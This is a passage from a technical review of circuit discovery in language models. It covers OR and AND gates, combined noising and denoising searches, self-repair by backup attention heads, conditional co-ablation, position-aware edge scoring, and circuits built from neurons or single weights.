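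EAP-IG should do better than plain EAP here, although Chen and colleagues didn't test it. If $x$ and $y$ rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the increase and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5. The finding that gradient methods miss OR gates entirely therefore applies to EAP, but not to every method that uses gradients.

### Searching in both directions at once

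Chen and colleagues' remedy is to search for a circuit that works under noising and denoising together. With $x$ as the clean prompt, $x'$ as the corrupted one, and $y$ and $y'$ as the corresponding next tokens, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,x')\big)+D\big(p_G(y'\mid x')\,\|\,p_C(y'\mid x',x)\big)\Big]$$

for a circuit of limited size. The first term is the usual one. In the second, the model runs on the corrupted prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its clean value, and the output should stay as it was. If the circuit omits $A_4$, the clean value of $A_4$ switches $B_2$ back on, and the term grows. This is stricter than the removal test. For the circuit made of only $B_1\to C$ and $B_2\to C$, all four $A$ edges carry clean values, $C$ returns to 2, and the omission shows.

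Each search method needs a small change:

- ACDC adds the increases in divergence from the two directions and drops an edge only if the sum is below the threshold.
- EAP adds a gradient score from the corrupted run to the one from the clean run. In the OR example, the gradient in the corrupted run is 1, so both branches become visible.
- Edge Pruning trains separate masks for noising and denoising and averages them, because the gradients interfere when it trains on both terms together.

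This at most doubles the cost of the original method.

To label the gates, Chen and colleagues compare the circuit found by noising, $C_N$, with the one found by denoising, $C_D$:

$$C_{\text{AND}}=C_N\setminus C_D,\qquad C_{\text{OR}}=C_D\setminus C_N,\qquad C_{\text{ADDER}}=C_N\cap C_D .$$

In the toy circuit, this puts all six edges in the right group.

### Results on GPT-2 small

They tested the combined search on IOI, Greater-Than and a syntactic agreement task, in which the model completes "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. These are the model's accuracies on IOI after removal of the circuit, where a lower score means that less of the ability survived:

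| Method | Edges | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

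The combined search beat noising at every size shown, with the largest margin for EAP, as the theory predicts for a method that misses both branches. Denoising alone achieved most of this improvement, and combining it with noising never lowered accuracy by more than another 0.05. The reason to combine them is that denoising alone loses AND edges, which makes its circuits less faithful. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, so the extra OR edges did not improve faithfulness. For EAP, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful, because plain EAP lacks even the single OR branch that a faithful circuit needs.

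The removal scores are weak evidence that the search recovered the OR gates in particular, because removing a few edges shared by every path can be enough to pass the test. If accuracy here means choosing between the two names, EAP's 0.09 is also far below chance and has the same problem as DiscoGP's 21% on grammatical agreement.

In a less prominent result that bears more directly on completeness, Chen and colleagues also sampled knockouts of two to five nodes and compared the circuit with the full model after each. With 30 samples, the average gap was 1.2 for ACDC, 1.3 for EAP and 1.6 for Edge Pruning, but 0.3 for their own method. Their method had the smallest gap at every sample size they tried, although they present these figures to show that sampled knockouts are too noisy to rely on. The standard deviations are large, at 0.6 or 0.7 for the three older methods.

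If the choice between OR branches is arbitrary, repeated searches should return different circuits, and including both branches should make the circuits more similar. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and measured the Hamming distance between the resulting circuits, which is the number of edges found in only one of the two circuits being compared. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the combined search reduced the average distance by 21.8 for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for Edge Pruning. The reductions were similar on the other two tasks.

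These reductions are modest. Two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ by up to 2,000 edges, and swapping one edge for another adds 2 to the distance, so a reduction of 89.6 amounts to about 45 swaps. Chen and colleagues report only the reductions, not the distances, so it is unclear how much disagreement remained. A search can also be stable but incomplete if it leaves out both branches every time, so the small reduction for EAP does not show that its circuits are complete.

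### The heads that each gate joins

Chen and colleagues then matched the gates that ACDC found on IOI to the roles in the hand-made circuit. The inputs to an OR gate were almost always heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. This makes sense if heads with the same role can stand in for one another.

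AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. Name movers depended on both S-inhibition and induction heads, and induction heads depended on both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The dependence of induction heads on duplicate-token heads is surprising, because Wang and colleagues describe the two as separate routes to the same signal. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers, and the final output summed the contributions of all three name movers. Of the three gate types, ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, which fits Mueller's expectation that most shared effects are additive.

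### Where the labels can go wrong

The sorting rule depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that didn't fit in the denoising circuit, and the rule will label them AND. Chen and colleagues varied the sizes and found the fewest apparent errors when the noising circuit was 3% to 12% larger, so they treated equal sizes as good enough. But with equal sizes, the rule always labels as many edges AND as OR, so the method can't reveal that a model has many more gates of one type than of the other. For example, if both circuits have 1,000 edges and share 600, the rule labels 400 edges AND and 400 OR.

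Activations are also continuous, so a gate's classification can depend on the threshold. Suppose $B$'s effect is 1 with both senders, 0.8 with only one, and 0 with neither. Noising one edge lowers the effect by 0.2, and denoising one raises it by 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1, both directions keep the edges, so the gate counts as an ADDER under the rule. With a threshold of 0.3, only denoising keeps them, so the same gate counts as an OR. Mueller anticipates the objection that overdetermination applies only to all-or-nothing causes, not to networks with continuous values. He replies that a search makes those values all-or-nothing when it decides which edges to keep.

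Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two circuits can't identify an exclusive-or gate, which responds when exactly one input is on. A greedy denoising search may also miss an OR gate that feeds one input of an AND gate, because restoring the OR gate has no effect while the AND gate's other input is still corrupted.

### Deleting an ability and looking for a second path

OR gates matter most when the goal is to remove an ability, since one surviving branch is enough to preserve it. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues removed circuits from a model that reproduced harmful answers with 92.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 29.2% when they removed an EAP circuit, 31.4% when they removed an Edge Pruning circuit, and 13.2% when they removed a combined circuit. They did not report how much the removals damaged the model's other abilities.

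*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem in two 7-billion-parameter models. It finds one circuit for the behaviour to delete and another for an ability to keep, and turns both into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a set of neurons whose alteration switches off the first circuit and leaves the second on. These formulas can't represent partial contributions, so ADDER gates become OR gates in the circuit to delete and AND gates in the circuit to keep. This conversion is cautious because it requires every input to an ADDER gate to be removed in the first circuit and kept in the second.

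A direct way to look for a parallel path is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with EAP-IG in four models, using circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. The second search found almost nothing in any of them. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that shares no edges with the first, but weaker evidence against parallel paths in general, since a parallel path may share an edge with the removed circuit. The paper also notes that redundancy could be spread over a much larger set of edges.

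## Backups that act only after an ablation

A parallel path can also contribute little in the intact model and start to matter only after researchers ablate the main one. The standard example is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues noticed when they ablated the name movers. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It makes both the main head and its backup look unimportant, because ablating either one alone changes the output little. The backup compensates when the main head is ablated, and the main head still works without the backup.

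### How later components compensate

In the IOI circuit, two of the three name movers are in layer 9, so heads in layers 10 and 11 normally read a residual stream that already contains "Mary". Ablating the name movers removes that signal, and the later heads behave differently.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative name movers, which subtract less from the score for "Mary" when nothing has promoted it. The backup heads instead promote "Mary" more strongly. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of backup head 10.6 to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

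Some of the compensation comes from the final layer norm and needs no backup at all. The layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually lowers this factor to $S'$, so everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on the right answer's logit when no other component reacts:

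$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

$\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.20-0.51=-0.31$ instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor fell 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, and every time when it was replaced with zeros.

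A later component can also compensate for an ablation by no longer cancelling part of the ablated component's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so a fixed list of backups would miss most of these neurons.

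### How much of the damage disappears

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named the phenomenon after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit with how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The logit should fall by at least the direct effect, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. It fell by less than that on most prompts and in most layers.

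In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, and later MLP blocks that had been lowering the prediction lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to learn backups.

Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial. On individual tokens it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed.

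They conclude that components differ so much in importance that circuit discovery can usually pick out a main head even after self-repair has hidden part of its effect. This doesn't help with finding the backups, because their measured effect is small before the main head is ablated.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), looks for backups by ablating each candidate twice. The researcher supplies a primary set $\mathcal S$, such as the three name movers. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after ablating the set $M$, so that $z_\varnothing$ are the intact logits. The score of a candidate $u$ outside the primary set is

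$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E\big(z_{\mathcal S}-z_{\mathcal S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big) .$$

The first term is the effect of ablating $u$ with the primary set removed, and the second is the effect of ablating it with the primary set present. A head whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions scores 0, however large that effect is. A backup scores high because ablating it has a larger effect when the primary set is removed.

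The function $\mathcal E$ turns a change in all the logits, $v$, into one number. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $t$, then for each prompt it is

$$\sum_t p(t)\,(v_t-\bar v)^2,\qquad \bar v=\sum_t p(t)\,v_t ,$$

and $\mathcal E$ averages this over the prompts. This is the variance of the change, weighted towards the tokens that the model considers likely. Raising every logit equally counts as no change. For small changes, half of $\mathcal E$ approximates the KL divergence. The researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer.

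### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores can't find a perfectly dormant backup. Their proof constructs a small model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is not. Two other units, $b$ and $n$, each output 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The score for the right answer is

$$q+(1-q)\,b .$$

This is an OR gate written as arithmetic, and $n$ plays no part in it.

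| Ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $n$ | 1 |
| Primary set | 1 |
| Primary set and $b$ | 0 |
| Primary set and $n$ | 1 |

In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, and ablating either one does not change the output. Their gradients also match, because the slope with respect to $b$ is $1-q=0$. Any score that uses only these three measurements must therefore rank $b$ and $n$ equally, although $b$ is a backup and $n$ is irrelevant. Once the primary set is removed, ablating $b$ changes the output but ablating $n$ still does not.

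The proof doesn't cover every method that leaves the model intact. EAP-IG with blended inputs, for example, gives $b$ some credit if $q$ falls below 1 on the blended prompts.

The difference between the two conditions comes from interactions. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in output from ablating $M$. For two units $s$ and $u$, the interaction is whatever their joint ablation does beyond the sum of the separate ones:

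$$I_{\{s,u\}}=\delta_{\{s,u\}}-\delta_s-\delta_u .$$

Gong and colleagues' IOI measurements give an example if we treat the name movers as one unit and the eight backups as another. Removing the name movers alone lowers the logit difference by 0.28, removing the backups alone lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. The interaction is $1.30-0.28-0.30=0.72$, so removing the backups after the name movers lowers the logit difference by a further $0.30+0.72=1.02$. If we used the squared change in the logit difference in place of $\mathcal E$, the backups' score would be $1.02^2-0.30^2\approx 0.95$.

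A larger primary set has an interaction for each of its subsets, and

$$\delta_{u\mid\mathcal S}=\delta_u+\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq\mathcal S} I_{R\cup\{u\}} ,$$

where $\delta_{u\mid\mathcal S}$ is the effect of ablating $u$ once $\mathcal S$ is gone. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms. CoAx obtains the total without measuring any of them separately, so it needs only two ablations per candidate. In exchange, it can't tell which name mover a backup covers for, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

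### Finding the IOI backups

The main test ran GPT-2 small on 96 IOI prompts and replaced ablated values with zeros. The three name movers formed the primary set, which left 141 candidate heads, eight of them known backups.

Removing the name movers eliminated a direct contribution of 2.52, yet the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The known backups therefore accounted for only about half of the compensation.

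Gong and colleagues compared rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | Model state | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, one layer at a time | Intact | 0.581 |
| Ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
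| Change in AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states accounts for most of CoAx's success at finding backups, since AtP\* does almost as well once it makes the same comparison. The fourth row qualifies the claim that backups are hidden in the intact model. Its method measures how closely the size of each head's output rises and falls with the name movers' outputs across prompts, and it finds the backups nearly as well as CoAx without removing anything. This is consistent with the proof, because the measure relates each head to others instead of scoring it alone. The EAP-IG result is also specific to the version used, which blends one attention layer at a time, so the layer-9 name movers keep working while it scores the heads in layers 10 and 11.

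Despite its AUC of 0.941, CoAx makes many errors near the top of its list. Only four of its first eight heads are known backups, and its first 20 include six of the eight known backups. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed. With the name movers removed, holding CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups.

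Gong and colleagues also checked whether any equally damaging ablation would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random trios of heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, overall change in output, and depth. Removing these trios instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40 (standard deviation 0.13). The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted. Rescaling does not explain the ranking either, because holding the normalisation factors fixed raised CoAx's AUC to 0.983.

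To measure completeness, they removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much each logit difference fell. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.24 after they added CoAx's top eight heads. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50, and the hand-found circuit had a gap of 0.30. Adding the top eight heads ranked only by their effect after the removal gave the smallest gap, 0.18, although just one of them was a known backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones. This test also covers only one of the many knockouts that Wang and colleagues' definition requires.

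CoAx needs a primary set to start from, so someone has to find the main path first. The set doesn't have to be complete, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Results on other models

No other model has a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and the model had to predict the copy. They then removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads that CoAx had selected, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct tokens fell. In all eight models, it fell more than when they removed the same induction heads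 with ten random heads. The ratio of the two drops ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

CoAx compares less favourably with other methods. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for CoAx and 6.86 for AtP\*, which scored heads in the intact model. In three of the eight models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the heads CoAx chose.

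A large drop in accuracy after removing a head is also poor evidence that the head is a backup. On IOI, removing the name movers and AtP\*'s top eight heads cut accuracy to 18%, though none of those eight was a known backup. Removing the name movers and the known backups left accuracy at 71%. So the eight-model result shows that CoAx finds heads that matter alongside the induction heads, but not that these heads compensate for the loss of the induction heads.

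A more direct test removed a primary set, then held each head at its intact output and measured how much repair was lost. CoAx scores correlated positively with this loss in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed circuits that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour, then searched for a second animacy circuit. In all four models, the best circuit from the second search recovered less than 0.05%. When only the 20 highest-ranked edges were removed, the best circuit still recovered less than 6%.

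However, removing a whole circuit and searching again can miss a backup for the last stage. The IOI backups depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers. Removing the whole IOI circuit but leaving its eight backups in place would remove the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from "John". A second search might then find nothing useful. The animacy circuits have a similar bottleneck, because the connection from the input to the first MLP block is among their most important edges. Finding a late backup would require removing only the late components, as CoAx does.

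### Whether backups really switch on

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already counteract the main ones in the intact model. In their account, an ablation removes what these components were counteracting and doesn't switch anything on, although the word "backup" suggests a part that becomes active after a failure.

They tested this by changing the main components gradually. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a component at its normal value. At 0 it is halfway between its values on two prompts with opposite answers, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite prompt. A part that switches on would show no change at first and then a sudden rise. A part that always responds in proportion would follow a straight line,

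$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda ,$$

where $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the right answer. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that it helps more as the main signal fades.

In four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later units had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative. As the dose fell, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the right answer (−2.1) to supporting it (3.9). On IOI, with 9.6 and 9.9 as the main heads, seven of the ten later heads tested fitted a line, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as any other, and the backups that fitted had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

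Head 10.6, whose contribution tripled in Gong and colleagues' experiment, showed no reliable response here. The difference may come from the intervention. At dose 0, the name movers still write a mixture of the two names, whereas they write no name when set to zero. A head that responds to whether any name is present would react only when the name movers are set to zero. All ten heads had reliable slopes with a different reference value, so the result for 10.6 depends on the reference value.

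Gong and colleagues' own data support a proportional response. When they weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, and almost half of the final effect was present before they removed anything. But a negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposes the answer in the intact model, since the IOI backups already support "Mary" there and support it more when the name movers weaken. Ahmad and colleagues' account therefore fits head 10.7 better than it fits the backups.

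Opposition between components is common in other models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, on ordinary text without any ablation. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. A layer also corrects less when the previous one contributes less, so some apparent self-repair could be this ordinary correction weakening. The pattern was not found in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups.

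### Whether backups belong in the circuit

One argument for including backups is that people often want a circuit to predict the effect of a change. A circuit that ends in only the three name movers implies that removing them should destroy the behaviour, but most of the behaviour survives. Someone who relied on that circuit to delete the ability would therefore fail.

A head may also be idle only on the prompts that the researcher chose. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers move names in more general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started moving names on the chosen prompts too. A circuit for the model's general ability to copy names would have to include these heads.

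The opposing view is that a circuit should explain how the model normally produces its answer, so it should exclude backups that act only after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation creates internal states that the model was not trained to handle, so some self-repair may be accidental. Rescaling by the final normalisation is a clear example, since it compensates for a missing head but is not a mechanism for the task.

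There is also no obvious limit on which backups to include. Which heads count as backups depends on which heads the researcher removes, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads. If the circuit included the backups for every set, it could contain most of the model. If adjacent layers routinely correct each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found, almost any later layer could qualify as a backup for an earlier one.

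For IOI, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because the backups also contribute in the intact model. Removing all eight from it reduces performance by 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers. They therefore belong in a circuit meant to explain ordinary behaviour, even if their effects look negligible when they are ablated one at a time. If a part has no effect on any ordinary input, even in combination with others, including it depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the behaviour or remove it.

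Gong and colleagues define completeness relative to a stated removal, so a researcher can report the main circuit and its backups separately. Someone who wants to delete the behaviour can then remove both, but this did not fully remove it in GPT-2 small. Without the three name movers and all eight backups, the model kept about half of its logit difference, and the right name still had the higher logit on 71% of prompts.

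## Heads, edges, neurons or weights

The backups in the IOI circuit are whole heads because Wang and colleagues searched over whole heads. A search over smaller units can include part of a head in the circuit and leave out the rest.

The table gives the number of units of each size in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. The counts of components, neurons and weights come from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). The edge count uses the method that gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small.

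| Unit | Number in Gemma-2-2B | What a search can separate | What it must keep or drop together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or MLP block | 234 | One component from another | Everything the component does |
| Edge | About 74,000 | The different receivers of a component's output | Everything one component sends to another |
| Edge at one token | About 74,000 per token, plus links between tokens | The same connection at different places in the prompt | Everything the connection carries at that token |
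| MLP neuron | 239,616 | The 9,216 neurons inside each MLP block | Everything the neuron responds to |
| Weight | 2.6 billion | The individual connections into and out of a neuron or head | Every use of that connection |

### Whole components and edges

If a head sends its output to two later heads and only one of them matters for the task, a search over heads keeps both connections, while a search over edges can drop the useless one. But an edge still carries everything that one component sends to another. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and a search over edges can only keep or drop both signals together.

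Testing large units prevents some omissions. Suppose that removing an MLP block raises the KL divergence by 0.5, and that this effect is spread evenly over 100 of its neurons. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC keeps the block. If it instead tests the neurons one at a time and their effects are additive, each removal raises the divergence by only 0.005, so ACDC drops all 100.

### Token positions

Most automated searches ignore where in the prompt an edge acts. They sum its scores over all tokens, then keep or drop the edge at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two resulting errors. Positive and negative effects at different tokens can cancel, just as they can across prompts, so the search drops the edge. Summing also ranks an edge with an effect of 5 at a single token below one with an effect of 1 at each of ten tokens, even if the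 model depends far more on the first.

They measured the cancellation by ranking GPT-2 small's edges on IOI twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel within each prompt and once adding absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made by a single method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. A similar comparison for the second error gave 17.5% against 3.6%. These figures show that the rankings disagree, but not how many of the affected edges the model needs.

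PEAP scores each edge separately at each token. It also adds edges between tokens, which other searches treat as internal to the attention head. When a head at the end of the sentence reads from "Mary", PEAP replaces the key or value at "Mary", or the query at the end, with its corrupted version. It then recalculates the head's output exactly and multiplies the change by the gradient.

Scoring by position is easy when every prompt has the same number of tokens. When lengths differ, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. PEAP adds up the scores within each span and averages them over the prompts. A language model can write the labels, and it does better when it is also given the tokens that most affect the answer. In the Greater-Than task, this information led the model to separate the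 first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human designers had, instead of putting all four in one span. The smaller circuits then became more faithful.

On Greater-Than, PEAP matched the faithfulness of ordinary EAP with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a search that ignores position can only keep an edge at every token or at none. PEAP also found smaller circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. These comparisons measure faithfulness, so they show that many edges are unnecessary at most tokens, but not that the remaining circuit is complete. Specifying positions also makes it possible to leave out positions that matter, as the Docstring circuit probably did.

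### Components are too general and neurons too variable

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, most of the same units should appear from one prompt to the next, and removing them should hurt that task more than others. Li and Subramani tested both expectations on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B.

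For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task circuit, reuse for that prompt is 87.5%.

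They then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed. A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit reduces accuracy as much, on average, as removing the task's own.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
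|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, ablating with zeros | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, ablating with means | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The component circuits are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. The neuron circuits are task-specific, but they contain very few of the neurons that score highly on any one prompt. The replacement value makes little difference to either result.

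MLP blocks explain much of the low specificity. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Gemma-2-2B consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. The circuit for the average addition prompt included all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and 35 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, so removing such a circuit reveals little about addition.

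The large share of MLP blocks also weakens one of the controls. Li and Subramani compared each removal with the removal of a random set from outside the circuit that had the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-2B, only two MLP blocks were outside the addition circuit, so no control set could match it.

They also tested whether components found in only one of two tasks' circuits were more specific to that task. For most tasks, removing these components hurt the other tasks about as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, where removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. A search over components can therefore isolate those specific to a task, but it rarely did in this experiment.

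The scoring method affected the component circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. At least one method must be leaving out many components that the other scores as important. High reuse across prompts doesn't show which one, because a method can omit the same components every time.

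Reuse of 3.9% means that a task's neuron circuit omits about 96% of a typical prompt's circuit. Many of the omitted neurons may be unimportant, because the 10% cutoff selects about 24,000 neurons in Gemma-2-2B for every prompt, even if only a few hundred matter. But some omissions are probably serious, since removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't reduce accuracy on that task. One reason is that the search covers only MLP neurons, so the circuit can't include the attention heads that move the names.

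Another reason may be that the model uses different units for different names. Li and Subramani ran the same test in Gemma-2-2B on sparse-autoencoder features, which are learned directions in the residual stream. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features which select the name vary between prompts. This is plausible, but each prompt's own set was at least four times as large as the shared one, so its size could explain some of the extra damage.

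A circuit made of units that recur across prompts can therefore omit whatever distinguishes one prompt from another, and smaller units make this more likely. Including every unit that any prompt uses would avoid this problem but make the circuit much larger. These results come from models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific.

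### Masks over single weights

A search over MLP neurons leaves out attention heads, and a search over components keeps or removes each head as a whole. In GPT-2 small, every head has four matrices of 49,152 weights each, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Suppose one head copies both names and dates, using different weights in its value matrix for each. A search over weights can keep the part that copies names and remove the part that copies dates, while a search over heads can show only that the head matters for IOI.

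DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, can assign individual weights to a circuit when it masks weights as well as edges. Adding the weight masks reduced the IOI performance of the part of GPT-2 small outside the circuit to chance. The drop was small, but we would expect it if some of the remaining ability came from weights that the edge search could not assign to the circuit.

Circuit probing, which Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced in 2023, uses weight masks to test whether a model computes a particular intermediate quantity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher trains a mask to find a small set of weights in one component whose output groups the prompts by that quantity. If removing those weights damages the behaviour, the model probably uses the quantity. This method can reveal one of several computations inside a head, but only if the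 researcher has thought of it, so it can't show that there are no others.

Finer masks also make it easier to build a circuit that the model doesn't have. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) cites earlier work in which masking networks with random weights produced good performance on vision tasks. With millions of weights to choose from, a search can find a subset that happens to do the task.

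### Models trained to have few weights

Even a faithful circuit of weights will be hard to read if every neuron has thousands of connections. To reduce the number of connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They lowered the share of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training, reaching about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

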